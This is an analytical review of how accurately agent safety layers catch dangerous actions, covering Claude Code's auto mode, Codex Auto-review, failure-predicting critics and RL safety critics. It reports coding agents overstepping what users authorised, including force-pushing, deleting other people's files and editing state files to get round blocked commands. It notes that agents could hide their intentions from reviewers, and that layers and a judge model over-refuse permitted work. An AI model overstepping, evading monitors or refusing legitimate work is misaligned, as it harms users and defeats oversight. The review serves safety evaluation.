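The heavier layer prevented most of the attacks, but it stopped 78% of all calls and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. Much of this disruption was unnecessary. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a layer, yet the heavier layer cut the agent's success on them from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter layer stopped 12% of calls and left overall task success almost unchanged, at 24.3%, but its overall effect on attacks wasn't statistically clear (p = 0.09). It did clearly reduce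 successful attacks on the Slack tasks, but the share of those tasks completed fell from 21.9% to 12.4%.

A layer that blocks this many calls would prevent some attacks even if it chose the calls at random. If each attack needed one particular call, random blocking at the heavier layer's rates would have let about 14 attacks succeed. Only four succeeded, so the judge's scores probably helped, though the paper has no run with random blocking to confirm this.

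AUROCs from the earlier test of 23 judges on fixed instructions would have predicted these results poorly. On the Slack instructions, the 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing, while Gemma-2-9B had 0.84. In the live Slack tasks, the layer using the 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 25 to 3. The layer using Gemma, tested at three thresholds between 0.90 and 0.98, stopped at most 3% of calls, and 20 to 28 attacks still succeeded. The AUROCs are rough because the fixed Slack test contained only five attacks, but the thresholds clearly mattered more than AUROC.

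A separate rerun compared the same 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes with and without each layer. The heavier layer prevented 34 of the 38 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on. The lighter layer prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only when it was on. The paper takes these new successes as proof that blocking leads the agent to act differently. That is plausible, but some may be due to chance. Without any layer, 45 attacks succeeded on these episodes in the first experiment and 38 in the second, so at least seven episodes ended differently for reasons unrelated to blocking. Comparing two runs without a layer, episode by episode, would have shown how many of the 22 to discount.

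### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a predictor from the effect of acting on its predictions. The critic in the study is a small language model that monitors an agent at work and predicts whether the agent will fail its task. It does not predict harm, but it interrupts the agent much as a safety layer does.

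Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic on 7,636 steps from two benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, whose tasks require web browsing and other tools. On held-out tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. It intervened when its estimated chance of failure exceeded 0.6, up to three times per task. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while the other left the action in place and gave the agent a warning. They tested both versions with raw scores and with temperature scaling. They also included a third benchmark, ALFWorld, which simulates household chores and was not used to train the critic.

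| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Rollback, raw scores | Rollback, scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
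| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version of the critic improved any agent's results. MiniMax lost at least 30 points on GAIA, and 34.5 when the warnings were based on raw scores. GAIA had only 30 tasks, but MiniMax also lost 25 to 29 points on HotPotQA's 100 tasks, far more than chance would explain.

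When left alone, the agent solved the lost HotPotQA tasks within its first two steps. In one task, it had to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

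Better timing would have helped only a little. In one comparison with the Qwen agent, the critic's rollbacks lowered the success rate from 57% to 51%, and equally frequent rollbacks at random moments lowered it to 49%. No threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 restored the original 57%. A perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have added 4 to 8 points.

Calibration mattered mainly because it changed how often the critic intervened. The best-fitting temperature for GLM was 8.81, which turns a raw score of about 0.97 into 0.6, and interventions fell from 2.5 per task to 0.7. For MiniMax, the temperature was 1.05 and almost nothing changed.

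On ALFWorld, where interventions helped, fewer interventions came with a smaller gain. Warnings raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% with raw scores and to 7.8% with temperature-scaled ones. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to fitting the temperature on question-answering tasks, which made the critic intervene too rarely on household chores. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they say elsewhere that they fitted the temperature on ALFWorld itself, and a difference of 0.8 points is too small for this experiment to establish.

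### What the high AUROC may have measured

A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can do little better than random timing, possibly because it detects hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts have the same score.

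In the larger collections of runs, over 99.9% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC combined runs from different tasks or different models. When the task and model stayed the same, monitors that read the early part of a run had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In replays with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same for coding agents. A score based only on how often other models failed an issue had an AUROC of 0.92, against about 0.62 for predictors that used data from the run. Adding that data to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction. This matters for retries, which can rescue a run that failed through bad luck but seldom help when the issue is too hard for the model.

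Vasudev and colleagues also calculated their AUROC across different tasks, so it may have the same weakness. A hazard estimator's AUROC could have it too. If database tasks cause most of the harm in a test set, an estimator that gives every database command a high score will have a good AUROC, even if it can't distinguish a routine query from a command that deletes a table.

### When interrupting an agent helps

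Whether an intervention helps overall depends on two rates. Run the same N tasks with and without the critic, and let p be the share that fail without it. Of these failures, the critic rescues a fraction r. Of the tasks that would have succeeded, it ruins a fraction d. The rescued tasks make up p·r of the total and the ruined ones (1 − p)·d, so

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The critic raises the success rate when p > d/(r + d), where p is the failure rate without the critic, r is the fraction of those failures it rescues, and d is the fraction of successes it ruins. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks with the Qwen agent, 42 failed without the critic. The critic rescued 7 of them (r = 0.17) and ruined 11 of the other 58 (d = 0.19). It would have helped only if the failure rate had been above 53%, so with the critic four fewer tasks succeeded.

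In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The formula gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

or a gain of 4.5 points. The critic ruined more than half of the tasks that would have succeeded and rescued only an eighth of the failures. It helped because almost everything was failing already. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or 82%.

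The pilot correctly predicted a gain on the full set of 202 tasks, but not its size. At the full set's failure rate of 94%, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points, but the Qwen agent's actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8. This isn't surprising, because 50 tasks with a success rate of 11% contain only about five successes from which to estimate d. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before any deployment, which should be enough to reveal a large loss like MiniMax's, but not to measure a small gain.

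(Their published totals of rescued and ruined tasks for HotPotQA and GAIA are best left out of the formula. They show 58 tasks rescued and 13 ruined for GLM, although GLM never did better with the critic than without it.)

### From failed tasks to harm

A lost task is not a safety failure, so the 30-point losses don't mean that a safety layer would cause that much harm. The formula carries over, however. Let h be the share of episodes that end in harm without the layer, v the share of those in which the layer prevents the harm, and w the share of otherwise harmless episodes in which harm occurs only with the layer on. The layer then reduces the share of harmful episodes by

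h·v − (1 − h)·w

Without a safety layer, 9.8% of the 389 episodes in the paired rerun were harmful. The heavier layer prevented harm in 89% of those episodes and caused it in 1.4% of the others, which lowered the harm rate by 7.5 percentage points. The lighter layer prevented harm in 76% and caused it in 6.3%, which lowered the rate by 1.8 points. At these rates, the lighter layer would increase harm if fewer than 7.6% of episodes were harmful without it, and the heavier layer would do so below 1.6%.

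These break-even points are probably too high for ordinary use. Some of w is chance, as the two runs without a layer suggest. Every episode in the test also contained an attack, and an agent can't be diverted into following an injected instruction if it never meets one. But a block can also lead an agent to make its own dangerous mistakes, for example by looking for a riskier way to finish the task, and these experiments didn't measure that.

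The trade-off also differs. Vasudev and colleagues count one ruined task as cancelling one rescued task, whereas a prevented harm may matter far more than a lost task. The heavier layer prevented 41 attacks and lost about 70 tasks, which is a good trade if an attack is at least twice as bad as a failed task. If only one episode in 1,000 contained an attack, and the layer disrupted ordinary work as much as it did here, it would lose about 1,700 tasks for each attack it prevented.

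### Learned safety critics

The safety critics used in reinforcement learning predict harm itself, and researchers usually test them with the layer switched on. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) proves how much harm an inaccurate critic can let through. The agent has a budget for expected future cost, such as the cost of entering a hazardous area. If the critic's estimate for the agent's plan exceeds the budget, the layer mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the expected cost back within budget. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the plan has an estimated cost of 0.8, the safest action 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. The layer then takes the safest action half the time. If the critic had mistakenly estimated the plan's cost at 0.4, the layer would not have intervened.

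Their theorem says that the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget, γ is the discount per step, and Δ is the critic's largest error in any situation. The starting budget must be large enough to cover the cheapest course of action that the critic can find. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the error by 200. An error of 0.05 therefore adds 10, which is as large as the whole budget in several of their experiments.

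An operator usually can't measure Δ, because the largest error may be in a situation the agent has never met. In simulations of six robot tasks, the average cost mostly stayed within the limit, with occasional small violations, so typical errors seem to do much less damage than the worst case allows. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) says the main risk of its probabilistic guarantees is "false confidence", since people may rely on them where the assumptions fail or where the training data barely cover extreme conditions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests safety layers on simulated diabetes treatment, also warns against relying too much on a layer whose predictive model may fail.

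The training method can cause an estimator to understate hazard. A common method trains two critics and learns from the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating reward. When the critics estimate cost instead, using the lower estimate understates the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reduce this bias by blending the lower estimate with the average of the two.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* goes further by training its critic to be pessimistic. An extra training term raises the hazard scores of actions that the current agent tends to choose and lowers those of actions already in the data. Actions that the agent favours but has rarely tried therefore look more dangerous. This matters because the safety layer draws up to 100 candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest score. If all the candidates were equally dangerous, it would pick the one whose hazard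 the critic understated most.

In five simulated robot environments, this approach reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The direction of the critic's error matters because it changes the paper's upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound falls by Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is now the critic's average overestimate of the extra risk from the agent's actions. If the critic understates that risk, Δ is negative and the bound rises. With γ = 0.99, an average understatement of 0.001 raises the bound by 0.1.

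Another approach is to intervene whenever the critic has too little evidence, even if the predicted risk is low. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) built a critic that estimates both the risk of an action and its own uncertainty about that risk. If either is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over and steers the robot to a safer position. They tested the system on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that learned to insert a USB plug. *SEVI* had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods, which typically respond to predicted risk alone.

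However, the recovery policy may share the critic's blind spots. Its training rewards actions that the same critic scores as low-risk, ignoring the uncertainty in those scores, and the safety layer doesn't check the policy's actions before they run. Shithil and Liu limit the danger by keeping the policy close to what the human demonstrators did.

Overly pessimistic estimates also cause trouble. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay safe over the next several steps. Their layer adjusts the robot's movements instead of blocking them. One version of the critic relied on a standard physics model to predict the robot's next state. On uneven ground, with random pushes that the model didn't include, its safety estimate for the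 predicted state dropped to about 0.5 in one run, while the estimate for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, and the layer made corrections the robot didn't need. Ju and colleagues point out that an error in the other direction could hide a real fall.

A second version learned the effects of actions from recorded movements. It coped better with pushes and rough ground, but worse when the robot's own commands were often noisy. The share of unsafe episodes that it predicted to be safe still rose from 8.0% on flat ground, where it had trained, to 17.6% on uneven ground. The exact figures are doubtful, because the same table gives an overall accuracy of 58% on uneven ground, which is too low to be consistent with its error rates. When Ju and colleagues doubled how far ahead the critic looked, from 25 steps to 50, it tended to become too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, and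 the robot generally did worse.

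## Error rates reported for deployed coding-agent safety layers

Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review, its counterpart in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, check actions on users' computers every day. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their own products, and outside researchers have tested both. For Codex alone, published miss rates range from 0.7% to 93%, mostly because testers chose different actions and counted different things as dangerous. All these figures are rates of wrong decisions at one fixed setting, so they don't show whether the underlying scores are calibrated.

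### Which actions auto mode checks

Many actions never reach auto mode's hazard estimator. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So does anything the user's settings always allow, although auto mode suspends settings broad enough to permit almost any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the estimator because people can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the estimator, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside that folder.

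The estimator is a prompted judge that works in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. An action runs if either stage allows it, so the second stage can remove false blocks and add misses, but it can't catch actions the first stage missed.

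The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the judge toward a bad decision, and leaves out tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones. These omissions also remove context. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up.

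A blocked agent can try another way, but three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a person.

Between March and August, Anthropic restored some of the context given to auto mode's judge, such as whether a repository contains unsaved work before a command that could discard it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 on. In earlier versions, this was true only for certain plans.

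### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic's March figures come from three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, and 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had approved.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
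|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags and 11% of the overeager ones. Whether this helps overall depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 1,000 actions the second stage avoids about 81 false blocks and lets through an extra 0.104 dangerous actions. At that rate, it does more good than harm if a missed dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. With the ratio of 1,000 used earlier, it would do slightly more harm than good.

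Anthropic points out that a false block usually leads to only one retry, which would make the second stage look even worse. But at a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and a person would have to step in, which auto mode is mainly meant to avoid.

### Vague approval taken for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, overwriting the history on the server, and the judge counts the request as permission. In other cases, the judge treats approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed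 its drawbacks.

A safety layer can also miss harm when the user did consent to the command, but it does more than anyone could guess from its text or the user's request. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. A compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and a database update also dropped three tables. The paper's own system tries the command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and shows the approver a short report of the effects, which was enough to block both commands. The sandbox adds about half a second to each command it allows.

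### How much 52 actions can support

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means 9 misses. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, so that figure is presumably an average over repeated runs.) A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, contains every true miss rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors:

|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)

The interval for the miss rate on overeager actions runs from 9.4% to 29.7%, so the data fit a layer that misses one in eleven about as well as one that misses three in ten. The interval for the synthetic leaks, based on 57 misses in 1,000 attempts, is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated those attempts rather than collecting them from an agent's ordinary work.

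The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes the 52 actions are a random sample of overeager actions, and they aren't. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. I would guess those are harder for a judge to notice too, in which case 17% is too low.

The false-block rate is estimated from far more data, but most blocks may still be wrong. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 100,000 actions the layer blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So 83 of 483 blocks are correct, or about one in six.

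| Assumed base rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% | 170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% | 2 |

All counts are per 100,000 actions. The uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect on the share of blocks that are correct. In the middle row, that share changes only from 18% to 15% across the miss rate's interval. The base rate has a much larger effect, and Anthropic hasn't published one.

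False blocks make it hard to judge a layer by how often it blocks something. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a block at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, and offers this as evidence that the layer is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so false blocks alone could account for the Gusto figure.

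### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode produced a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request made the user's aim clear but deliberately left open which targets the agent could touch, how much it could affect, or how risky the work was. They then compared 253 actions that changed something with an answer key listing what each request permitted.

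Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason is that its design assumes dangerous actions go through the shell, but 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the judge. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing the file in which the system recorded its state. This happened most in the cleanup of artifacts (stored files from builds or experiments), where the miss rate was 92.9%.

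Among the 160 actions the judge did receive, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. It blocked only 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions, so on these tasks it did no better than blocking at random.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 81.0% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to a fundamentally different workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory. That seems right, and the difference must lie in the dangerous actions themselves. Anthropic's were conspicuous enough for someone to object to them, whereas many in the stress test looked like ordinary clean-up work and were wrong only because they hit the wrong target. The rarity of dangerous actions in ordinary work can't explain the gap, because a miss rate is calculated only over dangerous actions. Chance can't explain it either, since the interval around 17% extends only to 30%.

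The number of such actions also depends on how a request is worded. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) gave Claude Code two versions of harmless tasks. The agent never overstepped when the request stated what it was authorised to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios when Qu removed that statement. A company whose users state what the agent is authorised to do could therefore have a far lower base rate than one whose users don't, even with the same agent and safety layer.

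### What OpenAI reports about Auto-review

Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, where the agent can edit files in its workspace but can't reach the network by default. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. Unlike Claude Code's judge, this reviewer receives tool outputs, and it can look things up before deciding, though it rarely does.

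*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

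In synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt-injection attacks, which try to hijack the agent through planted instructions. The prompt-injection figure covers only attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review. Even if so, the miss rate varies fourteenfold depending on which attacks are considered worth stopping.

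They measure usability by the reviewer's approval rate, which was 99.1% on a sample of requests that users had also approved. The reviewer's false-block rate was therefore probably below 1%, and it could be lower still, because some of the requests it denied may have been dangerous ones that users should not have approved. The approval rate is not evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

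OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. An agent that hides its intentions could make an innocent-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Three products on the same tasks

In November 2026, university researchers ran Ji and colleagues' 128 tasks on Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They counted only actions that reached each product's safety layer, so their miss rates are comparable with the 70.3% in the earlier test, not the 81.0%.

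| Safety layer | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked | Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 128 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 128 |

Again, none of the layers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The table can't be used to rank the layers, because each one judged a different agent's actions. Claude Code did best in the last column largely because its agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, while Codex's proposed 84.

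The figures also don't show that auto mode improved between April and November. The 95% interval for 13 misses in 24 actions is 35% to 72%, which includes the earlier 70.3%. The judge is also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 (42%) one time and 16 (67%) the other, compared with 13 (54%) originally.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the layers had enough information to judge the actions correctly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

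The researchers added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as the permitted owner and environment, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26% over two runs. False-block rates dropped to 2% or 3% for all three. Most of the failures in the stress test therefore came from missing information. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

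This doesn't fully account for the layers' errors. By Anthropic's criteria, auto mode should block a mass deletion based on a vague request, as in the branch-deletion case. A layer that applied this criterion consistently would have stopped more of the out-of-scope actions, but also more of the permitted ones, because it couldn't tell the two apart without the missing rule. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which is a lot to expect of a busy user.

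Using a more capable model as the judge didn't help. When the researchers repeated the test, Codex's reviewer missed 77 of the 84 actions, and a more capable model from the same company missed 82. In Claude Code, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1, but Opus 5.5 had refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the lower miss count was not evidence of better judgment. On 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, the change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

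In a common test procedure with several judge models, stating the limits cut the overall miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut it further to 2%. Tool outputs helped most with cancelled jobs, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. In these cases, the command often contains only a number, and the owner's name appears only in an earlier search result. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its judge to protect it from planted instructions, but this also removes information that can help a judge in ordinary work.

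Codex's remaining errors came instead from its reviewer's decision rule, which approved some actions even though the reviewer had correctly rated their authorisation as low. The reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

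### Deliberate attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported results from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got through. Anthropic strengthened auto mode, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

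An improvement on attacks that a developer has studied proves little, so the unseen attacks matter more. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks as well, the new miss rate would be

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.078

or about 8%, which is close to the combined figure. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so nobody can put an interval around these rates. It also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. For the same reason, the drop from March's 17% to August's 7% isn't a trend, because the two figures come from entirely different actions.

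The 12% and 7% figures come from Anthropic's report of an external test by Apollo Research. Apollo's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), contains no error rates. It lists deciding what counts as user authorisation among the main difficulties, which fits the misses that Anthropic found in its employees' sessions.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The testers built 72 attack scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. A security researcher later reported a successful attack outside this set, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

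### Why 720 attempts are not 720 trials

The ten runs of each scenario aren't independent, because an attack will probably have the same outcome each time. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would be 0.42%. If the ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 trials, and the bound would be 4.1%.

Real runs fall somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, the formula used earlier for correlated judges gives

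effective number of trials = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

| Correlation between runs | Effective trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The results can't show which row applies, because the correlation can't be estimated without any successes. Suppose 2% of all possible scenarios would always succeed and the rest never would. A random set of 72 would then have a 23% chance of containing none of the successful ones, no matter how many times each scenario was run. The testers would need more scenarios to tighten the bound.

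Even the weaker bound applies only to attacks like those Trajectory Labs wrote. The testers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. They did not do what a determined attacker would, which is to optimise them against the models or the safety layer in the test.

The result is also weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. With all of Claude Code's permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own and auto mode had at most about two to prevent.

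Without the Auto-review safety layer, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded, a far higher rate than Claude Code's without its own safety layer. With Auto-review, 42 (5.83%) succeeded. Auto-review therefore cut the success rate by about 69% in this test, but the remaining rate was still higher than Claude Code's. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and that version may perform better or worse.

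### Harm in flagged sessions

Attack tests can't show how much harm occurs in normal use, so Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. In 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

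These are the only published figures here that compare actual harm with and without auto mode, and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic checked. But they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they run longer, the extra flagged sessions lower the harmful share. For example, if the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, and manual approval would be slightly safer. The two would be equally safe if auto-mode sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often as manual ones, assuming that flagging finds all the harmful sessions.

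Users also chose their own mode, whereas in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people and auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is. If people who review by hand are more careful in general, auto mode could instead look less safe than it is. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions in each group or the share of all sessions that its systems flagged, so outsiders can't check how much of the difference would remain after correcting for such biases.

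## How people act when a safety layer is in place

Before auto mode, the usual check on a Claude Code command was a person reading a permission prompt. Replacing that person with a safety layer reduces harm if the layer misses fewer dangerous commands than people do, and if people don't respond by using the agent so much more freely that the extra risk cancels the gain. There is a fair amount of evidence on how much people miss, but much less on how a safety layer changes their habits.

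### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic measured how often people miss dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

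Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11.0%. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate only slightly, to 10.4%, with 110 dangerous commands still running. The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so people and auto mode tended to miss the same ones, as pairs of language-model judges do.

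Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so some of the drop could come from differences between testers.

Sampling error is a minor concern here, since the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. The setting matters more, because the testers worked in an artificial workspace, on code that wasn't theirs, and lost nothing by approving a deletion. Developers with their own files at stake would probably check more carefully. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

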